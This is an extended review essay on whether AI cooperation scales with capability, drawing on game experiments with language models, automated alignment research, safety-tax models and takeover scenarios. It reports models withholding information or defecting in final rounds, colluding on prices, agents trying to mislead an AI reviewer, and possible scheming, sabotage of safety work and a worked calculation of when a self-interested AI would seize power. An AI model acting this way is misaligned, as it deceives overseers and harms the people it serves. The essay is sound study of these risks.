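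Ordinary regulation already governs many dangerous technologies, but it may not be enough for a capable AI, which could find gaps in the rules faster than regulators could close them. Trivedi and colleagues add that liability laws alone did not make cars safe, and that manufacturers also had to build in seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones.

People who want to change course now argue that waiting for evidence of disaster would leave the change too late, because everyone would by then depend on the technology. They also point to harm that has already occurred, such as political polarisation from recommendation algorithms. This harm is evidence that systems can do their assigned job and still make society worse, though a recommendation algorithm is far less able to foresee or avoid harm than a superintelligence would be.

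### Does selection favour selfish systems?

Dan Hendrycks expects competition to favor selfish AI systems, meaning those that spread their own traits at the expense of others, even if they have no selfish feelings or plans. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection, because they vary, new versions resemble the old ones, and some versions spread faster than others. In his view, companies and armies under pressure to win will adopt whatever works best, which may include systems that deceive people and gather power. Competition might instead make AI cooperative without any special design, because customers would abandon systems that cheat and regulators would ban them.

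Evolution has produced much cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people. Animals help relatives because they share genes, and by analogy an AI would tend to help similar AI systems. Partners return favours while each has something to offer, and humans may eventually have little to offer AI systems.

The counterargument is that selection also acts on groups. Organisations whose AI systems can trust one another should outcompete those whose systems cheat, so selection would favour systems able to work in large groups. Suppose two firms run 100 AI systems each. In the first, 80 are cooperative and 20 selfish, and in the second it is the other way round. Both kinds multiply faster in the more cooperative firm, but within each firm the selfish ones do slightly better:

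| | Cooperative systems | Selfish systems | Cooperative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 80 grow to 192 | 20 grow to 52 | 80% falls to 79% |
| Second firm | 20 grow to 24 | 80 grow to 112 | 20% falls to 18% |
| Both firms | 100 grow to 216 | 100 grow to 164 | 50% rises to 57% |

The share of cooperative systems falls within each firm but rises across the two combined, because the more cooperative firm grows much faster. However, selfish systems keep spreading within each firm and eventually displace the cooperative ones, unless the firms remove the selfish systems or keep forming new groups that contain few of them.

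According to Trivedi and colleagues, selection favours cooperation when partners meet repeatedly and can recognise each other, when cheats suffer for cheating, and when all this happens before too much damage builds up. They think AI systems often don't meet these conditions, because a system can act anonymously, or its owner can retrain it and release it under another name. Their account fits the simulations by Tewolde and colleagues, in which selection increased cooperation when models had a mechanism such as reputation or contracts.

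Even if selection favours large cooperative groups, those groups may not include people. A well-coordinated firm with no human staff could outgrow one that employs them. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which language models colluded on prices at customers' expense without being told to. Similarly, Mohseni found that variants which leave resources to humans need strong enforcement to survive.

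### When helping costs nothing

Trivedi and colleagues argue that if greater capability were enough to make models cooperate, failures of cooperation would become less common as models improved. Researchers have since tested many models in simple games. In the easiest test, a model loses nothing by helping.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran groups of ten agents, all using the same language model, for 20 rounds. The agents started with different pieces of information from a set of 100. Each agent always had two tasks to finish, each requiring four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. An agent could request or send as many pieces as it liked, and it kept a copy of anything it sent. It earned revenue only from its own tasks, so it neither gained nor lost anything by sending information. But the researchers told all the agents to cooperate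 and maximise the group's total revenue.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. Simple programs that followed this policy finished 204 tasks. The table gives each model's result as a percentage of that total. In the last two columns, software took over part of the exchange.

| Model | Agents request and send | Software sends all requests | Software answers all requests |
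|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. Across the eight models, the correlation between performance and general capability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots, was only 0.16. But with eight models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so there could still be a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

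A group can do badly because its agents are unwilling to help or because they are bad at the task. When software sent all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to share, so a low score suggested that they were withholding information. When software answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work, so a low score suggested incompetence. The o3 agents reached 95% when software answered the requests and 15% when they had to answer them themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but was poor at asking and submitting.

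The agents' private notes point to the same explanation for o3. Yadav and colleagues found language about withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and agents had nothing to gain from bargaining.

The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. Its agents answered about 95% of the requests they received from each other, yet the group's score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests instead. The agents may have been willing to share when another agent asked but not when the request was automatic, or they may have handled the larger number of requests badly. So a low score in this test isn't always clear evidence of unwillingness to share.

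Yadav and colleagues then paid agents a bonus for each piece they shared, equal to a tenth of the value of a task. The o3 agents almost tripled their output, reaching about 49% of the best possible result, and GPT-5-mini's output rose by 75%. The bonus barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude Sonnet 4's results, as both had already shared well. Spelling out the best policy also doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%.

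A small payment was enough because the agents lost nothing by sharing. It did not need to change how much they cared about the group. An indifferent superintelligence could respond to payment in the same way, but a small payment would not work if the superintelligence could gain a great deal by not cooperating.

### Reasoning and self-interest

Models that reason at length before answering may find more opportunities to profit at others' expense. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the agents. An agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it does best by giving nothing. But if all seven give everything,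 each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. Agents can also join a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another.

Four conventional models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while OpenAI's reasoning models gave between 5.4 and 12.6. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design gave 18.3. o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero, and its stated reason was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

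This is weak evidence that reasoning itself made the models selfish. All the reasoning models came from one developer and differed from the others in more than their reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run. The instructions gave the agents no goal, so a model that maximised its own tokens may have been treating the game as an economics problem.

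### Developers, generations and memory

The developer's choices may matter more than the model's ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso reports that a model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

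The two extremes, GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6, come from different tests. GPT-5 Nano was among 16 mostly small models that played each other and fixed strategies such as always defecting. Opus 4.6 was among nine larger models that played only fixed strategies, with one trial per condition. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 5% after its partner defected, so its average depended heavily on its partners. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner cooperated, so the two models clearly differ a lot.

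Comparisons by size have the same weakness. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%, but the two groups faced different partners. Comparisons across generations of small models are fairer because those models took the same tests. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models over a similar period. Both companies were making their models more capable, so capability alone can't explain the opposite trends. Differences in training are a likely explanation, though Affonso could not identify which ones mattered.

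Memory is one capability that researchers can vary without changing the model. In theory it should support cooperation, because a player can't reward or punish behaviour it doesn't remember. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play together for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds each copy could see. They tested seven models in four social dilemmas. A short memory usually helped cooperation, but a longer one reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

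In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in that game with either history, but in the public goods game its cooperation fell from 75% to 4%. Greater size therefore prevented the drop in cooperation in only some situations.

The main problem seems to be uncooperative behaviour in the record of earlier rounds. When Liu and colleagues showed models 80 rounds of a trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated, cooperation recovered substantially. Reasoning sometimes made the problem worse, perhaps because models used it to list times when other players had failed to cooperate. In the game where this effect was greatest for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the model always cooperated when it answered immediately but only 7%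 of the time when it had to write out its reasoning first.

Training could reverse the decline. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of reasoning about long-term gains in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Its cooperation also rose from 35% to 100% in a trust game it was not trained on. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate out of habit as well as to look ahead, and a partner could exploit that habit.

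### The last round

A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to cooperate in a round it knows is the last. Of these tests, the last round is therefore the most similar to the situation of a superintelligence that has nothing to fear from people.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had three models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against partners that followed a script. Their average rates of cooperation were similar, at 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Gemini 3. But in the last round against generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated with a partner that had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, its choice depended partly on the emotions the partner's face had shown.

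Two systems can therefore have nearly the same record of cooperation but behave in opposite ways once nobody can punish them. An average over many rounds would hide this difference, and years of good conduct by an AI still too weak to do otherwise might hide it too.

de Melo and colleagues also tested how well models understood the game. They used a variant in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Three older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. Some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have come from confusion. The newer models, all of which can reason at length, also cooperated more with generous partners in the prisoner's dilemma, at 91% compared with 74%. This counts against the idea that better reasoning generally makes models selfish, although the two generations differ in many other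 ways.

Affonso found a similar contrast in last rounds, though not for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 59% of them, which is consistent with the other study because some of its partners were much less generous. But Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in a last round, whereas de Melo and colleagues found that Gemini 3 cooperated reliably when its partner had a good reputation. Their study tested each model only ten times per condition, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The models' choices probably depended on how the researchers presented the game and the partner.

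Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may cooperate in the last round because they value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that they failed to reason backwards from the end of the game. If they do value cooperation, a more capable successor with the same values should cooperate too, but if they cooperated by mistake, a more capable successor might stop cooperating.

### Intelligence and cooperation in people

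Human experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of intelligence. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted volunteers by their scores on a reasoning test and had people with similar scores play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. The higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With experience, cooperation rose to almost 100% in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones.

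This difference disappeared when the researchers reduced the chance of another round. Intelligence seems to have helped people recognise a profitable long-term strategy and follow it consistently, but it did not make them cooperate regardless of the incentives. In a later experiment, the same economists linked part of the difference to mistakes that less intelligent players made in carrying out their strategies.

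A superintelligence should make very few such mistakes, so it might cooperate more reliably than people do in dealings with equals that could last a long time. But the volunteers all had the same power over each other, and none could win everything by defecting once. If a superintelligence could win everything by defecting against humans once, the skill that helped the volunteers cooperate would help it recognise that it no longer needed to cooperate.

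### From small games to superintelligence

These experiments show that cooperation doesn't always improve with capability. The o3 agents could do the task but mostly failed to share, and OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative over several generations. But the experiments also don't support the idea that cooperation declines with capability, since Google's models became more cooperative and newer models understood the games better. The most useful finding may be that a bonus, a clearer instruction or a little extra training sometimes changed cooperation more than moving to a different model did.

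Developers have already replaced most of these models with more capable ones, and Affonso's results show that behaviour can change quickly from one generation to the next. These trends are therefore a poor basis for predicting how superintelligence would behave. The models have also learned from extensive discussion of the prisoner's dilemma, so their choices may partly repeat what textbooks recommend. Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters to reduce this problem, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs.

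Most of the games also lack the kind of adaptation that concerns Trivedi and colleagues. Scripted partners don't change their strategy when a model learns to exploit them, and groups made up of copies of one model don't show how it would treat people or rival systems. Nobody outside these games gains or loses anything, so a high score could reflect either healthy cooperation or collusion.

The players are also equally strong throughout, and none can rewrite the rules or prevent the others from playing. A more relevant experiment would give one player a growing chance of ending the game and taking all the points, and record when it stopped cooperating. Suppose the repeated game has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a 90% chance of another round after each one. A player that expects mutual cooperation to continue, at 3 points a round, can expect 30 points in total. If seizing everything is worth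 100 points and a failed attempt is worth nothing, a player that cares only about its own score attacks once its chance of success exceeds 30%. If a model still cooperated when its chance was 99%, concern for its own score would not explain why, although it might behave differently if it could keep real resources instead of points.

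## Whether one safe generation of AI makes the next one safer

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) points out that leading AI models already help to develop their successors. If the first highly capable systems were cooperative, people could use them to help keep their successors cooperative, and those successors could do the same for theirs. Whether this would lower the later risk depends on how much safer each generation makes the next.

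### Ten generations

Suppose AI develops through ten generations, and each has a 10% chance of failing catastrophically if the earlier ones did not. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table compares this result with the results for a falling failure rate and a rising one.

| Chance that a generation fails | All ten succeed | All ten succeed, if the first is certain to |
|---|---|---|
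| Stays at 10% | 35% | 39% |
| Starts at 10% and halves each time | 81% | 90% |
| Starts at 10% and rises by a fifth each time | 4% | 5% |

Guaranteeing the first success adds only a few percentage points if the failure rate then stays the same. Early success helps far more if it lowers the failure rate for later generations. Lowering it may be difficult, because more capable systems may be harder to make safe. If greater capability alone would double the failure rate with each generation, research would have to remove three quarters of that risk to halve the rate instead.

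Some evidence suggests that particular faults become rarer in later models. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, and suggested that better training environments were the cause. But its tests before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did. Fewer faults also don't always mean a lower chance of catastrophe, because the remaining cases can do more harm.

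### Two feedback loops

In another 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that people should try very hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem. This labour could strengthen safety progress (the ability to develop more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it). For example, AI systems could run alignment experiments, forecast the effects of a new model, or design ways to verify an agreement to slow down.

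Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the safety loop, people use safe AI to improve their safety methods, evaluation and restraint, which lets them safely use more capable AI for the same purpose. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or hold it back. If AI took over capabilities research while alignment research still depended on slow and scarce human experts, he would expect disaster unless alignment were fairly easy or people greatly restrained development.

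He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Suppose AI becomes useful enough at 100 on some scale of capability and could take over at 200. The sweet spot then lasts as long as capability takes to double, which might be four months, or one month if AI-driven research speeds up progress. Precautions that raised the takeover threshold to 800 would triple its length, to three doublings.

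The period when AI can help researchers a lot but can't yet take over looks like a good time to slow down. An earlier pause would give researchers less help, and a later one would leave them working with more dangerous systems. But Carlsmith accepts that people should be sceptical of developers who race to build dangerous AI and promise to slow down at the last moment. Developers who practise restraint earlier might also find it easier later. And this period may never come, if AI becomes able to take over before it can help much.

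Once AI could disempower humanity, people would have to rely on it to choose not to. Carlsmith thinks AI could still help with safety at that stage, but only if earlier work had made its motives trustworthy enough.

In a companion essay, Carlsmith proposes a nearer target, an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. So if humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the automated researcher first and use it to speed up the remaining work. Some critics object that people would have to solve alignment before they could trust an AI to work on it. Carlsmith replies that people could keep checking the AI's work, so they would not have to trust it completely.

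### The safety tax

How much each generation must help depends on how hard the next one is to make safe. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, describes this difficulty as a safety tax, the extra cost of building safely. He measures it as total safety spending divided by total capabilities spending. At a tax of 10%, a developer that has spent $100 billion on capabilities must also have spent $10 billion on safety.

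The tax can change as a technology becomes more powerful. Some problems have a lasting solution. After engineers invented error-correcting codes, for example, they could use them with little overhead wherever signals were unreliable. But computer security keeps producing new problems. If alignment is like error correction, one safe generation of AI could solve it for all later ones, but if it is like computer security, every generation will need new work.

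Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on a dangerous technology to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. Weak technology needs little protection, and mature technology needs only known methods. In between, developers also have to do the research to find those methods. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come with mildly to moderately superintelligent systems.

A sudden rise in the safety tax would be hard to meet. Suppose total spending on capabilities grows from $100 billion to $120 billion while the required tax jumps from 10% to 50%. Total safety spending must then grow from $10 billion to $60 billion, which takes about 70% of all new spending. Earlier systems could help by doing some of the safety research in advance or more cheaply. But a developer whose early systems were safe at a tax of 10% may have neither the budget nor the habits to pay 50%.

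Developers might be able to afford a high safety tax if they paid it on only some of their work. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), Ozzie Gooen suggests reserving expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and does 1% of the work, total costs rise by only 9%. Research on aligning a successor would be an obvious task for such an agent. However, developers would have to sort tasks correctly, because an ordinary agent could do great damage with one dangerous task mislabelled as routine.

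### What automated researchers can do so far

Anthropic published a fairly direct test of this kind of delegation in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small language model, tried them and shared the results. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general ability.

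The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had not been trying to improve, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

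Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, because each person had up to eight hours and could not revise a proposal after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They conclude that AI can find promising methods at a scale people can't match, and that people can then refine them. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

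In the experiment most relevant to later generations, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best attempt used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but the two models were close in capability, at 156 and 158 on a widely used index. Luck may also have raised the 65%, because Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts to improve the score on that same audit. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

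Agents have done much worse at research that has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agents again ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate computing budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

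They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and never started over. Each left more than half of its $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them the papers were not good enough, they added caveats and narrowed their claims. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

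Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. Still, the main runs in both studies used the same model, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference.

The results suggest that developers can delegate the search for a better method when they already have a measure they trust. Delegating decisions about what to measure, or whether a system is safe, is much riskier. In one of the rejected papers, the agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. An agent that made the same mistake in a safety assessment might run a few tests for deception, find no deception, and conclude that the system was honest.

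### Flaws that pass to successors

A first system with a hidden flaw might pass it on to its successors. If each generation keeps 95% of the previous generation's concern for humans, only about 60% is left after ten generations. If each generation also repairs four fifths of what would have been lost, about 90% is left. People who favour delegation hope to get such repairs by moving in small steps and using several systems with different weaknesses, so that each could detect the others' faults. But even 90% might be too little, because in Mohseni's model a very capable AI with insatiable goals may need an α above 0.99.

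An AI system would probably want to fix errors in its reasoning, but if it protects its goals from change, as Omohundro expects, it might deliberately pass a flaw in those goals to its successor. Carlsmith also worries that a power-seeking AI would do good work on capabilities but sabotage work on safety.

Such an AI would be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Scheming might not arise in the systems developers want to use, or developers might detect and remove it. Training a system until it passes a test for scheming may only teach it to hide its scheming. To reduce this risk, developers can keep some tests out of training and use them only to decide whether to start again with a different method. Carlsmith also considers getting good research out of a scheming system, but finds this quite scary because people would then depend heavily on checking the research itself.

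Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues collected, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent repeated a run hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a system that is trying hard to avoid it.

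### Work that humans cannot check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is scheming. They argue that even AI systems that don't intend to deceive could produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a system's behaviour after release. If people reward an AI for work that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they can't see. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers are not used to looking for, and produce more research than they have time to read.

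Combining the evidence is also hard because studies can share the same error. Suppose each of ten studies has a 50% chance of mistakenly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all ten clear it about one time in 1,000. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten are wrong because they share a false assumption, they all clear it about one time in ten. Studies are especially likely to share an unnoticed assumption when copies of one model carry them all out.

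In other sciences, later experiments often expose bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this kind of correction, because people might discover a mistake only by releasing a dangerous system.

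Carlsmith is more hopeful, because some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. People can check whether a score has improved, and they have a good record of judging research that makes testable predictions. They have a worse record with conceptual research, which they can assess only by thinking about it. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, AI systems could criticise each other's arguments, and researchers could train a system on tasks people can check and study how it behaves on tasks they can't.

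Bowkis and colleagues agree that these approaches are the leading candidates but think both have serious gaps. Breaking a hard question into easier ones still leaves judgements that experts disagree about, and current methods don't deal well with errors that many studies share. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is slightly encouraging, because AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But both of the reviewed papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

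### Capabilities research may speed up first

The agents in the Anthropic study were trying to improve a score. Much capabilities research also has clear scores, so AI may speed it up sooner than it speeds up most alignment research. Suppose a new generation takes 24 months to build and 12 months of alignment research to make safe, so the alignment research is finished in time. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, developers finish the new system in 2.4 months but need six months to make it safe. The first generation would have doubled the speed of alignment research and still left the next one more dangerous.

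Carlsmith replies that the difficulty of checking AI's work slows capabilities research too, and that businesses have strong reasons to overcome it. The agent's failed paper on detecting changes in data supports him, because it addressed a question in ordinary AI research. But Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If improving scores is enough for progress, capabilities research could still move faster than safety research.

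Chen and colleagues think alignment might also fall behind because harder failures may appear only when a system works on a task for days. Each test of a remedy would then take much longer than the half-hour training runs in their study. Carlsmith thinks restraint would remain extremely important even if automated alignment research worked, because developers might need as much time as possible.

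### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

Some philosophers argue that safety work could do harm even if it succeeds at first. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb. With the chalk she will get higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be better to refuse. They argue that safety work may do for AI what chalk does for the climber:

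1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The conclusion of the argument is that people should not do safety work on AI. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to decide which premise is false.

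Safety work could backfire by delaying the first failure until AI can do more damage. Suppose a failure in the first generation does 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows by half with each generation. If every generation has a 50% chance of failing, the expected damage from the first failure is 2 units. If safety work cuts that chance to 40%, the expected damage rises to 4 units.

Premise (3) is plausible for safety work that lets developers keep building more capable AI, but not for a halt, which would stop them. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper seems to overlook a pause or halt, which the reader said is the main safety measure people are arguing for.

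Premise (2) is doubtful because it considers only how bad the first failure is. Cappelen and colleagues themselves imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is a larger one, but saving it is clearly right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that nobody can be sure later AI disasters would happen anyway, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions against them.

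They also accept that some measures both prevent falls and soften them, like handles on the rock face that a falling climber can grab. Satiable goals might work this way, since they leave more room for error in an AI's other values.

The argument also depends on premise (1), that failure is certain. If every generation has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of avoiding failure falls below 1% after 44 generations. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves each time, there is an 81% chance that no generation ever fails. A slower decline might not be enough. If each generation's chance of failing is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, and so on), a failure is certain eventually, though it would take more than 500 generations to become more likely than not.

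Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that safety will improve fast enough. Safety depends on people, such as programmers and regulators, whose reliability is limited. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, which destruction does not. Even if AI's power to protect keeps pace with its power to harm, random fluctuations will sometimes put harm ahead, and the results will be worse as both powers grow.

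Human fallibility is the most persuasive of these reasons. If it kept the chance of failure at 1% or more in every generation, a failure would eventually be certain, and more likely than not within 69 generations. But Cappelen and colleagues don't show that the chance of failure has such a minimum. Automated research might lower the chance by depending less on people, though it would also produce more work that people couldn't check.

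The number of generations may be limited too, because people could stop developing AI or run out of important improvements to make. If each of ten generations has a 1% chance of failing, there is about a 90% chance that none will. But a system can still fail after development stops. Replying to critics of their related paper *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider alignment failure over thousands of years. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 adds up to about 39% over 5,000 years. One of the critics, Rory Svarc, objects that they have not shown that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity at all.

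A rare failure of a very powerful system could still do enormous damage, so showing that failure is not certain does not fully answer the argument. In the example where damage grows by half each generation, suppose that with safety work the chance of failure starts at 40% and halves each generation. There is a 39% chance that AI never fails, and the expected damage is about 1 unit, half of what it was without safety work. But if the chance of failure falls by only a quarter each generation, the expected damage grows without limit as the generations pass, even though AI may never fail.

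If extinction is the worst possible outcome, there is a limit to how much damage an AI failure can do. Once AI is powerful enough to cause extinction, postponing the failure no longer makes it worse and might give people more time. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that people might have less time, because AI that seems safe attracts funding, which could bring the dangerous system sooner.

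## Whether a cooperative first system could stop later uncooperative ones

Better alignment methods make AI safer only if developers use them, and a careless or hostile developer could still build an uncooperative superintelligence. Early success might also protect people from this if the first cooperative system could prevent others from building dangerous systems or stop the ones they build.

Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that the first superintelligence would probably be very powerful, because it would plan better than people and quickly invent new technology. It might well have no rival and be able to block any interference with its main goal. If that goal was friendly to people, it could also protect them from other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to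 survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence, whereas if superintelligence came first, they might avoid the danger from nanotechnology.

Stephen McAleese makes a similar argument in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war, accumulate as long as the world remains vulnerable to them. Step risks come from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese expects total risk to stop rising soon after that event, because either a catastrophe will have happened or the superintelligence will prevent all later ones. He thinks an aligned superintelligence would, by definition, not be a danger itself and would be powerful enough to remove every other danger.

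The definition doesn't guarantee that much power. A system could exceed people in nearly every domain and still fail to stop a virus that spreads before anyone detects it, or another superintelligence that is almost as capable.

### Three kinds of protection

The protector could be a single dominant system, a coalition that stays ahead of everyone else, or a general improvement in defences that leaves nobody in charge. These need different things to work:

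| | Dominant system | Coalition with a lasting lead | General defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Stops anyone else from building a dangerous system | Members limit who can build one and look for violations | Better security, detection and medicine make attacks fail |
| **Lead** | Large enough to act before rivals can resist | Can be smaller, but members must keep it for as long as the danger lasts | Long enough to install defences before attackers are ready |
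| **Attack and defence** | Can work even if attack is easier, provided the protector acts first | Can work if few outsiders are able to attack | Fails if any catastrophic attack is too cheap and easy to stop |
| **Right to act** | Must act in countries that never agreed to it | Members agree, but outsiders may not | Relies mostly on ordinary law and consent |
| **Control** | One company, government or AI holds all the power | Members can restrain one another | Many organisations share the work |

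A coalition of governments and developers might use their own AI systems to restrain dangerous ones. It would then depend on those systems refusing to collude against people.

### How large a lead

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every four months, a developer with a three-month lead has a system about 1.7 times as capable as its nearest rival's, and one with a year's lead has a system eight times as capable. If AI-driven research shortens the doubling time to one month, a three-month lead gives the same eightfold advantage. In 2003 Bostrom thought that AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days, which could make even a short lead decisive.

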